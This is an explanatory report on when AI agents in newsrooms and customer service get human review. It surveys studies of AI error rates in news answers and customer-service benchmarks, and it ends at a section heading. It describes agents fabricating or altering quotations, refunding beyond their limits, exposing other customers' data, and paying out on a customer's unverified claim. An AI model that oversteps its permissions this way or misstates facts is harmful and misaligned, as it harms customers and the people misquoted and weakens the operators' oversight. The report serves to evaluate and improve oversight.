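# When AI agents in newsrooms and customer service need human review

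## What does it mean for a person to review an AI agent's work?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over several steps and can act along the way, for example by publishing a text or issuing a refund. *Consumers using AI to help manage their telecoms services*, by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, similarly describes systems that can plan, coordinate and execute tasks with a high degree of autonomy. News publishers use agents to find, write and check stories. Companies use them to answer customers, look up orders and issue refunds. People used to do this work, and editors or team leaders checked some of it. An agent can do the whole task without anyone checking it, so each organisation has to decide at which points, if any, a person should review the work.

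"Human review" can mean several things, which differ mainly in whether a person checks the agent's work before or after release. Release is the moment when a text reaches the public or a customer, or when an action takes effect. A reviewer can stop a mistake before release but can only repair it afterwards. Publishers mostly check before release, while service desks mostly let the agent act and pass the conversation to a person on request.

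### One news item and one refund

*Mediahuis trials use of AI agents to carry out 'first-line' news reporting* (Tobitt) describes a chain of agents that the Belgian publisher Mediahuis was trying out in February 2026. The chain could turn a document such as a town council's minutes into a news story. A commissioning agent searches a database of sources and picks material that suits each publication's readers. A writing agent drafts the article and a multimedia agent finds pictures. A legal agent and a fact-checking agent then look for problems. Finally, a person reads the story and publishes it.

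That last step is the obvious place for a person to step in, but there are others. Long before the minutes arrive, someone chooses which sources the agents may use and which subjects they must avoid. An editor can also pick or reject the story before any agent starts writing. After publication, an editor can correct or withdraw the article, though by then people may have read it and changed their plans.

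Suppose a customer writes to an online shop that her £40 kettle arrived cracked. The agent looks up the order, reads the returns policy, decides that she qualifies for a refund, instructs the payment system and tells her that the money is on its way. A manager can limit beforehand what the agent may pay out. An employee can approve the payment, take over the conversation, or read the transcript the next day.

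The news item is published once, but the customer asking for a refund reads each reply as it arrives and may act on it. Checking every reply first would put a person back into every conversation, which defeats the purpose of the agent. A company can instead let the agent reply without review but require a person to approve the refund before it is paid. Telecoms firms in Britain seem to think similarly. Comms Council UK, a trade body, told Ofcom in March 2026 that its members use chatbots for simple queries, but that at the complaints stage AI mainly assists human staff, for instance by summarising earlier contacts. It reported little interest in leaving complaints to AI alone.

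### Four arrangements

In **prior review**, a person with authority to change or stop the output checks it before release. The Plain Dealer in Cleveland works this way. According to The Spokesman-Review's *An Ohio newspaper has a new star writer. It isn’t human*, the Plain Dealer tells readers in a note on each AI-drafted article that AI tools helped produce it and that staff reviewed it. How many errors prior review prevents depends on the catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer stops, which depends on what the reviewer can see. A reviewer who sees only a clean draft about the swimming pool can spot an absurd claim, but not that the agent left out a reopening date given in the minutes.

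What the person is approving also matters. *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents* (Kahn, 2026) describes how RuntimeWire, a US outlet that its founder Ryan Merket built around AI agents, published a story about rogue agents at OpenAI three hours before Wired. Merket noticed the disclosure in the transcript of a conference talk and gave the transcript to his system. The agents compared the disclosure with official materials and records of earlier incidents. Merket judged that the story was newsworthy and the public record strong enough, and the first version went online about six minutes after he had supplied the transcript. That left little time to compare the wording with the sources, so he was probably reviewing the decision to run the story more than the story itself. Merket also decides in advance what the system may publish automatically, so a single outlet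 can approve some stories individually and others by a rule set beforehand.

A **handoff** transfers a conversation from the agent to a person, either at the customer's request or by the agent's decision. It helps when the agent or the customer recognises that the case is too hard for the agent. It doesn't help when an answer is wrong but sounds right, because neither of them has a reason to involve a person. Handoffs can also fail when the customer asks for one. Parloa's *Where Have All the Hotlines Gone?* (2026) covers nearly 4,000 test contacts with more than 800 companies. When the automated chat failed and the test customer tried to reach a person, the handoff succeeded only 10% of the time. Parloa sells AI agents for customer service and gains if existing chatbots look bad. More importantly, 92.5% of the chatbots it could classify ran mostly on fixed rules, so the figure is weak evidence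 about modern agents. It does show that a company can offer automated chat without a working way to reach a person.

**Sampled review** means that a person checks a selection of outputs after release. This is too late to protect customers who have already received a wrong answer, but it can find faults that repeat, though slowly if they are rare. For example, if a service desk handles 10,000 conversations a week and the agent misstates the returns policy in one of every 500, 20 customers a week get a wrong answer. Staff who read 200 random conversations a week have about a one in three chance of finding any of that week's errors. They need six weeks to have a better than 90% chance of finding one, and by then about 120 customers have had the wrong answer. These figures assume that staff recognise the mistake when they see it. Drawing more of the sample from refunds or complaints helps if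 that is where the faults are.

With **no review**, no person routinely looks at the output, either before or after it goes out. There may still be checks and a responsible person. At Redazione Zero, an Italian general-news site that Kahn also describes, two agents gather news separately each morning, one using Anthropic's models and the other OpenAI's. The system selects and writes the stories. Model checkers, which are other AI models that accept or reject the first one's output, can block publication. The publisher, Emilio Salmeri, approves nothing beforehand, but he writes the rules. These keep the system away from some of the most dangerous subjects by barring it from covering crime or the courts and from giving medical advice. Arab48's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل غرف التحرير* (2026), an Arabic account of the same interviews, adds that a story normally needs two independent sources, that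 the site promises to answer readers' objections within 48 hours, and that Salmeri alone decides on corrections and withdrawals.

A ban on court reporting prevents false reports of convictions more reliably than a tired editor would. On permitted subjects, though, any error the model checkers miss reaches the public, and a reader has to notice it. Salmeri accepts responsibility for the results, which establishes who answers for mistakes but does not prevent them. Editorial responsibility in law is a separate matter.

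### What can go wrong

The errors that review should catch fall into seven types. The examples are invented and mostly continue the two cases above.

| Error | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | The agent invents a fact, quotation, source or company policy and states it as real | The article quotes the mayor calling the pool closure "heartbreaking". She never commented. |
| Misattribution | The agent gives a real statement or fact to the wrong person or source | An opposition councillor warned about the cost. The article gives the warning to the council's engineer. |
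| Omission | The agent leaves out something that changes the meaning | The article reports the closure but not that the pool reopens in June. |
| Outdated information | The agent states something that used to be true | The agent promises 60 days for returns. The shop cut the period to 30 last month. |
| Unauthorised action | The agent does something that it was able to do but had no permission to do | The agent's limit is £50, but the payment system accepts any sum. It refunds £400. |
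| Missed handoff | The agent keeps a conversation that it should have passed to a person | The customer asks three times for a human and gets the same help article three times. |
| Disclosure of private data | The agent reveals personal information to someone with no right to it | The agent reads out the address of another customer with the same surname. |

These errors call for different kinds of checking. A reviewer needs the source as well as the text to find a fabrication, a misattribution or an omission. An unauthorised action may leave no trace in the conversation, since "your refund is on its way" reads the same for £40 and £400, so someone has to check the payment record. Approving drafts will never reveal a missed handoff, because no draft shows a transfer that did not happen. Staff find missed handoffs by reading whole transcripts, so reviewing a sample of conversations works better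 here than checking single replies. Private data is the hardest case for review after release. A newsroom can correct an article and a shop can try to recover a refund, but neither can undo the disclosure of someone's address to a stranger.

### Containment and resolution

Customer service departments often judge their AI agents by the containment rate, the share of contacts that end without a human agent, whether or not the problem was solved. The resolution rate is the share of contacts in which the problem was solved. Wonderchat's *Containment rate*, a glossary entry from a chatbot vendor, states that containment includes conversations that customers abandon.

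Suppose 1,000 customers contact a shop. The agent passes 300 to staff and keeps 700, so containment, the share of customers who never reach staff, is 70%. The agent solves the problem for 400 of those 700, or 40% of all customers. Another 180 give up, and 120 leave satisfied with a wrong answer. If the shop then hides the button for reaching a person, and 100 of the 300 who used to get through give up instead, containment rises to 80% while the share of problems the agent solves stays at 40%.

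Resolution is the better measure, but it depends on who decides that a problem is solved. If the software counts every customer who leaves content as a resolved case, the 120 wrong answers count as successes and the rate rises from 40% to 52%. If the company then divides by the 700 contacts that the agent kept instead of all 1,000, it can advertise a rate of 74%. Salesforce's *AI Customer Service Automation in Australia*, a vendor's page, acknowledges that most platforms do not measure resolution in a standard way. A high containment rate is close to useless for deciding how much review an agent needs, because missed handoffs raise it.

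### How far unreviewed work has spread

Few news outlets are designed around agents so far. Kahn cites a database that lists about 30 worldwide. Far more AI text reaches readers through established publications and sites that copy them.

Quartz, a business news site that the Canadian software company Redbrick bought in 2025, is an example of how cursory review can be. Waugh (2026), in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, reported for the trade paper Press Gazette that nearly all of the site's daily reporting appeared under one byline, with at least 52 articles on 8 October 2026 and probably around 20,000 words a day. Most of the material was rewritten from other sources, and a detection tool rated one feature as entirely AI-written. The number of articles is stronger evidence of cursory review than the tool's rating. If one person handled all 52 in an eight-hour day,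 each got about nine minutes, including the time to choose and produce it. That is enough time to read an article of some 400 words, but not to check a series of articles on subjects as different as drug research, the stock market and dog breeds.

We News, which covers more than 100 Canadian cities, has no visible human staff. Global News carried a Canadian Press investigation of the site on 3 October 2026. The site's "journalists", including a grey-haired editor-in-chief, are AI personas and are labelled as such. The detection company Originality.ai examined just over 200 articles under one persona's name and identified them as AI-generated. Its chief executive said they were rewrites of stories from real newsrooms. When reporters tried to reach a human, their message to the contact address bounced, so readers had nobody to whom they could report a mistake. Readers can learn from a label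 that AI wrote an article, but they also need to know whether anyone checked it. Other sites hide their use of AI. Straight Arrow's *Cluster of AI news sites suddenly go dark* linked at least 21 sites in four countries whose reporters did not appear to exist. The sites vanished in June 2026 after a journalist contacted their creator.

In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) used a detector called Pangram to check 186,507 online articles from 1,528 US newspapers, dated June to September 2025. Pangram labelled 9.1% of them as AI text, 5.2% wholly and 3.9% in part. The rate was 1.7% at newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. The researchers then read 200 of the flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that 7 disclosed the use of AI.

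The team, led from the University of Maryland, included staff of the company that makes Pangram, so the detector deserves some suspicion. However, Pangram flagged only 5 of 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022, when ChatGPT had just been released. At that rate, false alarms would explain fewer than 200 of the roughly 17,000 flagged news articles. A larger doubt comes from a second detector, which agreed with 78% of Pangram's AI labels in a test set. The researchers attribute the disagreement mostly to texts of mixed authorship. The true share could therefore be somewhat lower than 9%, but not close to zero.

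A detector cannot show whether an editor read an article. The audit's best evidence on this comes from a smaller check by hand, in which Russell and colleagues reviewed 100 articles that Pangram had labelled as AI-generated and 100 that it had labelled as human-written. They found at least one hallucinated claim, such as a made-up quotation or a wrong statistic, in 41 of the first group and 5 of the second. All of these articles had already been published, so either nobody had checked the 41 or somebody had and missed the error.

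Customer service has no equivalent count of contacts that an AI agent closed without a person. The nearest official figures are Ofcom's, which cover users. In September 2026 it reported that 8% of UK adults online use an AI tool in connection with their telecoms services, and 6% use one to resolve a problem. Those figures include general assistants as well as the companies' own systems. *Customers prefer third-party GenAI to chatbots* (IT-Online, 2026) reports a survey of 3,566 customers by the consultancy Gartner, in which use of company chatbots had not changed measurably since 2022. Customers were about three times as likely to take a service problem to an outside AI tool as to a company chatbot. If an outside tool gets a shop's returns policy wrong, the shop cannot review the answer because it has neither a draft nor a transcript.

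## How often does AI get news work wrong?

Published error rates for AI in news work range from about one output in ten to more than half. These rates come from different tasks, judges and definitions of error, so an editor can learn very little from a percentage alone.

### The BBC's first test

In December 2024 the BBC put 100 questions about the news to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, which are public assistants that search the web to answer questions. The BBC told them to use BBC News sources where possible and lifted its usual block so they could read its site. BBC journalists who knew the subjects rated the answers and found significant issues in 51% of them and at least some issues in nine out of ten (Tobitt, 2025, *Most generative AI responses based on news content contain inaccuracies*).

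Narrower definitions gave lower rates. The Hill's *‘Significant inaccuracies’ found in AI-generated news summaries* reports that 19% of answers citing BBC content introduced factual errors. Owen (2025), writing for Nieman Lab, left out that condition and gave the 19% as a share of all answers. The BBC also found eight altered or missing quotations in 62 answers that quoted it, and reported this as 13%. Owen repeats the figure as 13% of quotations, but the BBC divided the number of faulty quotations by the number of answers. If some answers contained several quotations, the share of faulty quotations was lower.

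Some faults were also more serious than others. Gemini stated that the NHS recommends methods other than vaping to smokers who want to quit, when the NHS does recommend vaping to them, and a reader could act on that error. The BBC also objected when Copilot ended an answer by crediting Keir Starmer with "a comprehensive plan", a phrase that a subeditor would quickly delete.

### The larger test

Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries ran a similar test in 14 languages. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of such broadcasters, coordinated the test with the BBC and reported the results in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). The organisers chose 30 questions from real audience searches and put them to the free versions of the same four assistants. Each broadcaster asked the assistants to use its material where possible. A total of 271 journalists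 rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written each one.

They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, and 81% had some fault when smaller issues were included. Sourcing was the most common significant problem, affecting 31% of answers, followed by accuracy at 20%, missing context at 14% and confusion of opinion with fact at 6%. An accuracy error was significant if it could materially mislead the reader. An answer could fail on sourcing because the cited page did not support the claim or because it gave no link, so a fully accurate answer could still count towards the 45%.

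The table breaks the results down by assistant. Its last two columns come from the EBU's published counts. The facts column excludes misquotations, and the quotations column covers only answers that contained quotations.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Facts | Quotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 20% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 4% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 11% |
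| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 11% |

Gemini did far worse than the others overall because of poor sourcing, but it had the fewest answers with significant factual errors. In 42% of its answers it gave no link to a specific page, and 54% contained attributions, such as "according to RTVE", that were wrong or unverifiable. The EBU suspects that the request to use a broadcaster's own material may have caused this. If so, part of the 45% reflects Gemini's reaction to one phrase in the question. The rate for the other three assistants together was about 34%.

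Quotations matter more to a newsroom because a false one can harm a named person. Across all four assistants, 12% of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations had significant errors in those quotations. In an answer about a strike by Birmingham's refuse collectors, Perplexity changed a union leader's "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions" but kept the quotation marks. Two other quotations in the same answer appear to be fabricated. The altered quotation is probably harder to catch, since it keeps the speaker's meaning and an editor would have to compare it with the original to see the change.

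Excluding sourcing problems, the share of answers with a significant issue also varied widely by subject, from 9% for the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup to 48% for whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. The assistants had particular trouble with stories in which the facts had changed. Weeks after Pope Francis died, three of the assistants still named him as the current pope in some answers, and Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date of his death.

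The judges had an interest in the outcome. Public broadcasters compete with the assistants for audiences, and the EBU used the results to press for regulation and better treatment of its members' material. Project teams rechecked every issue that a journalist had rated significant, which should have removed some unfair marks. The recheck was probably less useful for finding errors that journalists had missed, and participants reported that assessing a single answer could take several hours. The published examples are specific enough for outsiders to check, so the broadcasters' interest casts more doubt on the borderline ratings than on the finding that the assistants made serious mistakes.

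### Have the rates fallen since?

BBC journalists found significant issues in 51% of 362 answers in the BBC's first round of testing and in 37% of 237 answers in the second, which was the BBC's share of the larger test. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance alone, and it came even though the second round used free versions and the first mostly used paid ones. However, the second round's questions may have been easier, because the organisers had to choose them further in advance and were therefore less likely to include breaking stories. The share of answers with significant accuracy problems fell only from 31% to 25%, which could be due to chance.

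NewsGuard, a company that tracks falsehoods online, measured a change in the other direction, a rise in chatbots' false answers about the news. It blamed the rise on chatbots no longer declining to answer. They declined 31% of NewsGuard's questions in August 2024 and none a year later, according to figures the EBU cites. A newer assistant can therefore do worse on a test simply because it has stopped declining questions. The same problem could affect newsroom agents that are told always to deliver a draft.

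There is less evidence from 2026. In January, the readership research body Polskie Badania Czytelnictwa presented a Polish repeat of the international test, with results close to those from other countries (Markowska, 2026, *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*). In July, the EBU was still citing its 45% figure at a United Nations side event (Advanced Television, 2026, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*).

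NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (August 2026) describes a different, more recent test. The US broadcaster and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread since December 2025. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. On average the chatbots debunked these stories about three-quarters of the time. They did better than ordinary search engines, while the AI summaries at the top of search results did worse.

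NPR's result is not directly comparable with the EBU's, so the two do not show that the error rate fell from 45% to 25%. Unlike the EBU, NPR put a known falsehood in its questions. It checked whether the chatbot rejected that falsehood and did not assess links or balance. The 25% of answers that failed did not necessarily repeat the falsehood, since an answer can challenge a story without properly debunking it. A test of one known falsehood will also miss subtler failures. Jordaan (2026) warns in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* that chatbots can get the facts right and still lend legitimacy to a conspiracy theory through poor context and judgement.

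### Answers from supplied documents

All these tests used public assistants that answered questions using the open web. A newsroom agent usually works from material someone has chosen, such as the council minutes in the Mediahuis example, and the publisher can tell it how to cite and when to stop. The EBU's rates are therefore a poor forecast of how often such an agent's drafts will be wrong.

In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) tested AI tools on tasks closer to editorial work. They collected 300 documents about the legal fight over banning TikTok in the United States, half of them news articles and most of the rest legal papers. They put five questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from uploaded documents and cites them. The questions ranged from a broad one about the main arguments to requests for details from particular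 court cases. They repeated each question with 10, 100 and 300 documents, though ChatGPT could take no more than 100. One researcher read all 40 answers sentence by sentence and marked hallucinations, meaning plausible statements that the documents did not support.

Twelve of the 40 answers (30%) contained at least one error. The rate was 40% for ChatGPT (4 of 10) and Gemini (6 of 15), and 13% for NotebookLM (2 of 15). The paper's results section swaps the counts for ChatGPT and Gemini, but the method section and the other totals match the counts given here. The samples are so small that one more faulty answer would have raised NotebookLM's rate from 13% to 20%, and its lead over the other two could be chance. Hagar and colleagues treat the figures as a guide to the kinds of error, not as precise rates.

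The tools rarely invented names or numbers, although several of the marked passages contained made-up quotations. More often, they made unsupported claims about a document, such as that it was written for a general audience, or presented someone's opinion as fact. For example, a senator's view of TikTok's dangers became a statement that the dangers existed. In the council story, a councillor might say in the minutes that repairing the pool will cost twice the estimate, and the draft might report that it will. An editor who checks only names and figures would miss this error because the number matches the minutes, so the editor also has to check who made the claim.

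The researchers classed about a third of the hallucinations as mild, meaning questionable details added to otherwise correct information. Others would have embarrassed a newspaper. ChatGPT, for example, presented the proposed ban as retaliation for Chinese policy, a motive that the document it cited did not mention.

### Do narrower tasks produce fewer fabrications?

Reported error rates seem to fall as the task narrows, from 45% for open questions to 30% for answers from supplied documents. The Norwegian newspaper Bergens Tidende estimates that about one in ten AI summaries of a single finished article needs a fix. The usual explanation, that AI systems invent less when given the source, is plausible, but these three figures are weak evidence for it.

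These figures count different things. Much of the EBU's 45% comes from bad or missing links. If only accuracy counts, the rate for open questions is 20% for significant errors and, by the EBU's counts, about 48% when minor factual inaccuracies are included. The 30% for supplied documents includes both mild and serious hallucinations, so it falls between those two rates. The EBU's journalists judged answers against the facts on the day, whereas Hagar and colleagues judged them against the documents. A summary that is faithful to last year's article on a recycling centre's returns policy may be wrong today. An editor's "fix" can also include rewording a clumsy sentence.

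Length alone could produce much of the drop. If an AI system gets one sentence in 50 wrong whatever the task, and the errors fall independently, 33% of its 20-sentence answers will contain at least one error, but only 10% of its five-sentence summaries will. In practice errors cluster (Gemini's faulty answers to the TikTok questions averaged four hallucinations each), which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. Length may also help to explain the high error rate in the AI-labelled newspaper articles that Russell and colleagues checked by hand, because a full article has many more sentences that could be wrong than a summary does.

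Comparisons within a single test are fairer because the judges and definitions stay the same. In the EBU's test, simple questions with settled answers had fewer problems. But one of the worst results came from a very narrow question about how many people died in the Myanmar earthquake, where 47% of the answers had a significant issue other than sourcing. The death toll kept changing while the story was live, and old articles with outdated totals stayed online.

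The TikTok test is an even clearer counterexample. Its most specific question needed only two particular documents but demanded detail from them. ChatGPT and Gemini hallucinated in all five of their answers to it, regardless of the number of documents, compared with five of their 20 answers to the other questions. NotebookLM handled it more reliably, which suggests that how a tool finds and cites passages matters as well as the task, but the sample is too small to be sure.

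A task can be hard even when the source is narrow. The Washington Post's podcast tests and Bergens Tidende's summaries both started from finished articles, but the podcast tests had a much higher failure rate. A podcast script turns written reporting into speech, so the system must reword, compress and attribute almost everything.

At most, this evidence supports the conclusion that supplying the source changes which errors to expect. Doing so removes many search errors, such as outdated pages and invented links, but leaves errors of interpretation and attribution, and some false quotations. Asking for less rewriting probably reduces the remaining errors, but comparing rates from separate studies can't show this.

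A publisher can compare the error rates of AI summaries and longer rewrites by having the same system produce both for 200 of its own articles. Editors would check each version against the original article by the same rules. If 20 of the summaries had errors, the true rate would probably lie between 7% and 15%, which is precise enough to compare with the rate for the rewrites. The editors would need to record wrong facts, lost attributions and matters of style separately, and repeat the test when the supplier changes the model.

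All but one of the error rates below were measured on models at least a year old. They show what kinds of mistake to look for, but a publisher should not assume that a system it buys today will have the same error rates.

| Task | Tested | Models | What counted as an error | Rate | Predates current models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open news questions (BBC) | December 2024 | ChatGPT with GPT-4o; Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity of that time | Any significant issue | 51% | Yes |
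| The same test, answers citing BBC content | December 2024 | As above | Factual error | 19% | Yes |
| Open news questions (EBU) | May–June 2025 | Free versions, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash | Any significant issue | 45% | Yes |
| The same test, accuracy only | May–June 2025 | As above | Significant error of fact or quotation | 20% | Yes |
| The same test, answers with quotations | May–June 2025 | As above | Significant error in a quotation | 12% | Yes |
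| Answers from supplied documents (Hagar and colleagues) | July–August 2025 | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, NotebookLM | Any statement that the documents did not support | 30% | Yes |
| Published US newspaper articles labelled as AI-generated (Russell and colleagues) | Articles from June–September 2025 | Unknown | At least one hallucinated claim | 41% | Yes |
| Questions built on foreign propaganda (NPR) | Published August 2026 | Chatbots available in mid-2026 | Failure to debunk the false story correctly | About 25% | By a few months at most |

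## How often do AI agents get customer service wrong?

The best AI agents now complete almost nine in ten simulated requests about flights and shop orders, but only about half of a set of banking requests that depend on hundreds of internal documents. These rates come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. Unlike the news tests, which graded text, customer service benchmarks also check what the agent did to the customer's account.

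### How a customer service benchmark works

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) described the test that many later ones build on. The researchers worked at Sierra, a company that sells AI agents for customer service. In the test, a language model plays the customer from a script that the agent can't see. The agent has a written policy and tools for looking up and changing records in a database. The two exchange messages until the simulated customer ends the conversation. A program then compares the database with the one correct end state and checks that the agent's messages contained whatever information the customer needed.

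In one retail task, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per order, so she can't do both. Following her script, she asks how much each option would save and chooses the one that saves more. The agent passes if it gives her the amounts, $54.04 and $41.64, returns the bottle and changes nothing else.

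The conversation can take any course, since the script leaves only one correct outcome. The weakness of this method is that an agent can break the shop's policy and still pass, for example by returning the bottle without asking Mei to confirm.

In 2024 the best of 12 models, GPT-4o, completed 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy from the agent's instructions, GPT-4o's retail score fell only from 61% to 57%, while its airline score fell from 33% to 11%. It had apparently relied mostly on common sense in the retail tasks, so a shop with unusual policies could expect more mistakes than one with ordinary policies.

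Researchers read 36 of GPT-4o's failed retail conversations. In just over half, the agent gave the customer wrong information or took the right kind of action with a wrong detail, such as picking the wrong lamp for an exchange. In a quarter, it misapplied the policy. In most of the others, it completed only part of the request. One customer wanted a wrong address corrected on every order, and the agent stopped after checking one. A real customer might not notice until a parcel went to the wrong address.

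### Succeeding every time

A service desk meets the same request again and again, so the average success rate leaves out something important. Yao and colleagues therefore proposed pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at the same task. If it succeeds in c out of n trials, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(c,k) / C(n,k)

and the benchmark's score is the average over all tasks. C(n,k) is the number of ways to pick k trials out of n, so the fraction is the share of those picks that contain only successes. For an agent that succeeds in 6 of 8 trials, pass^2 is 15/28, or 54%.

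Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of success on every attempt at every task. Its pass^8, the chance that it succeeds at the same task eight times in a row, is 0.9^8, or about 43%. Another agent might handle nine kinds of request perfectly and always fail at a tenth. If all ten are equally common, its average success rate and its pass^8 are both 90%. Staff could make the second agent safe by sending the tenth kind of request to a person. No such rule would help with the first agent, because any of its conversations might go wrong.

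AI agents' failures cluster strongly by task, though not completely. If every retail task had been equally hard for GPT-4o, its 61% average success rate would have given a pass^8 (the chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at a task) of about 2%, but the measured figure was just under 25%.

Current models show the same pattern. In *CRM-Agent-Bench*, Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026) of Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer records, tested 16 AI systems three times on each of 555 tasks. The best system, Gemini 3.8 Flash, passed 85.5% of tasks on average. If every task had been equally hard, it would have passed about 63% of them in all three runs, but it passed 78% (434 tasks) in all three. On the other 121, it succeeded only about a third of the time.

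The likely reason is that some requests are hard on every attempt because they involve an unusual rule or several linked changes. A model that misreads the rule once will tend to misread it again, so a customer who starts a new chat about the same problem may get the same wrong result.

Chance still affects the results. Gemini passed 480 tasks in its second run and 480 in its third, but 15 tasks went from pass to fail and 15 from fail to pass. A company that tests an agent only once on each kind of request before launch will misjudge how well it handles some of them.

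### Scores since 2024

Researchers have since extended the original benchmark. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes a version with 114 telecoms tasks in which the customer also has tools, so the agent must guide the customer through part of the repair. *τ-Voice* tests agents in spoken conversations. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) adds 97 banking tasks and a library of 698 documents that the agent has to search.

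The recent retail and airline scores in the table come from *J-tau* (2026), for which Yano, Hirako and colleagues reran the English tests on 11 models while building a Japanese version. The recent banking score comes from the *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, a ranking by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently.

| Tasks | Best score when the test came out | Best recent score |
|---|---|---|
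| Retail | 61% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 89% (Qwen3.5-397B, 2026) |
| Airline | 35% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 87% (GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.2, 2026) |
| Banking | 26% (GPT-5.2, March 2026) | 51% (Qwen3.8 Max, late 2026) |

The agents have improved, but their scores are not exactly comparable with those from 2024 because the tasks and the simulated customers have changed since then. Qwen3.5-397B scored 98.5% on the telecoms tasks.

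Some of the remaining failures come from flaws in the benchmark. Yano and colleagues found that about a tenth of the airline and retail tasks were invalid. In some, the script didn't specify which of several payment cards the customer wanted to use, so an agent could fail by choosing a card other than the one in the answer key. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 19 of its 150 attempts at the airline tasks, and 13 of those failures were on six tasks that the team had to repair. On the 41 airline tasks that needed no change, the model succeeded 95% of the time.

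Other faults inflated the agents' scores. The original scoring software discarded an attempt if the agent kept returning empty replies or malformed commands. Under those rules, a very small model, Qwen3.5-4B, scored 93% on the airline tasks. When Yano and colleagues counted the discarded attempts as failures, as the table does, its score dropped to 29%. In December 2025, Princeton University's *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard withdrew one agent's results because the examples supplied to that agent included some of the test tasks.

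Scores on old, familiar tests may therefore be too high or too low. For a company with a long rulebook, the banking test is probably a more useful guide. Each task requires about 19 documents and between one and 33 actions, and the agent must learn from the documents which tools exist. Searching is only part of the difficulty. When Shi and colleagues gave the agents exactly the documents they needed, the best agent still completed only 40% of the tasks.

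Their examples of failure would be familiar to a call centre manager:

- A customer asks the bank to dispute a payment and also to raise her credit limit. The bank rejects any increase while a dispute is pending, so the order of the two steps matters, but many agents simply followed the order in which she mentioned them.
- A customer asks which account pays the highest referral bonus, and the agent assumes that he means credit cards.
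- The system shows that a dispute is still under review. The customer claims that the bank has approved it and asks for the money, and the agent pays without checking.

Unwarranted assumptions and inefficient searching made up about 23% of the failures, while taking the customer's word made up only about 4%. These shares are rough because an AI model sorted the failures into types. Taking the customer's word may still deserve more attention, because a dishonest customer can repeat a trick that works.

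Agents have improved on these tasks during 2026. Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, a later update from the benchmark's owner, reports that GPT-5.5 completes 37.4% of tasks on a single attempt and 20.6% four times in a row. Sierra presents the second figure as more than double the 9.3% at launch. However, the original paper reports 13.4% for the launch model with a different search method, which makes the improvement closer to 50%. Artificial Analysis has since recorded three models at just over 50%, which are too close together to rank with confidence and still fail about half the tasks.

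### Right result, wrong procedure

Checking the database catches mistakes that reading the conversation would miss. In one task set by Banerjee and colleagues, an agent gave a correct reply and took the right actions in the right order, but processed a $15.50 purchase twice. The only sign was the customer's loyalty balance, which was 310 points instead of 155. Across the four systems the team examined most closely, grading only the replies would have raised the measured success rate by about 11 percentage points.

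Customer support was by far the hardest of the nine business areas in the Salesforce test. The 16 systems averaged 56% on it. The best, Muse Glimmer 30B, scored 68% but ranked only twelfth overall, so the overall winner may not be the best choice for a company's service desk.

The benchmark also measures unauthorised actions. In 165 of the tasks, the agent had to avoid certain actions, such as using a prohibited tool, changing a protected record or entering another customer's details. The systems avoided all such actions in 91% of attempts, but completed the whole task correctly in only 67%. The remaining 9% includes cases where the software blocked the prohibited action, so fewer may have taken effect. The 91% is also an imperfect measure of good judgement, because an agent that does nothing breaks no prohibition.

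In regulated businesses, the procedure can matter as much as the result. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 120 tasks in banking, telecoms, insurance, healthcare, utilities and government benefits. In one task, a customer of a US bank reports an unauthorised payment orally. If the bank also wants the report in writing, it must say so at the time and give the address to send it to. An agent can file the dispute correctly but omit this notice, and a check of the database will not reveal the omission.

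The agents reached the right outcome in 69% of 840 runs, but they both reached it and followed the required procedure in only 14%. In banking, they reached the right outcome in 94% of runs, but also followed the procedure in only 6%.

The 14% figure warrants caution. A run fails if it misses a single requirement, however minor. In 329 of the 466 runs that reached the right outcome by a faulty procedure, the only grader to object was an AI judge. The models tested were not the newest, and the best, GLM-5.1, scored 22%. Genesys, which sells call centre software, partly funded the work.

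The judge does not seem to have been too harsh, though. The published accuracy figures imply that it passed 33 of 120 runs that a human expert also graded, while the expert passed 27. This check is weaker than it looks because the team had used the same runs to adjust the judge, and the expert was a software engineer, not a lawyer. The exact rate of omissions is doubtful, but they are common enough that a company in a regulated business should test for them separately. GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash both achieved the right outcome in 77.5% of runs, but they both achieved the right outcome and followed the procedure in only 22% and 13% of runs, respectively.

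Yu and colleagues also examined a possible safeguard. In their test, the agent could normally only prepare a form, which the software submitted once the customer had confirmed the details. When they let GPT-5.4 submit forms itself, its full success rate fell from 21% to 1%, mostly because of extra checks on how the agent submitted the form. Without those checks, the rates were 21% and 18%, a difference that could be due to chance. Making the customer confirm a refund can stop the agent from submitting the wrong one, but it won't stop the agent from forgetting to give a notice.

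### Private information and handoffs

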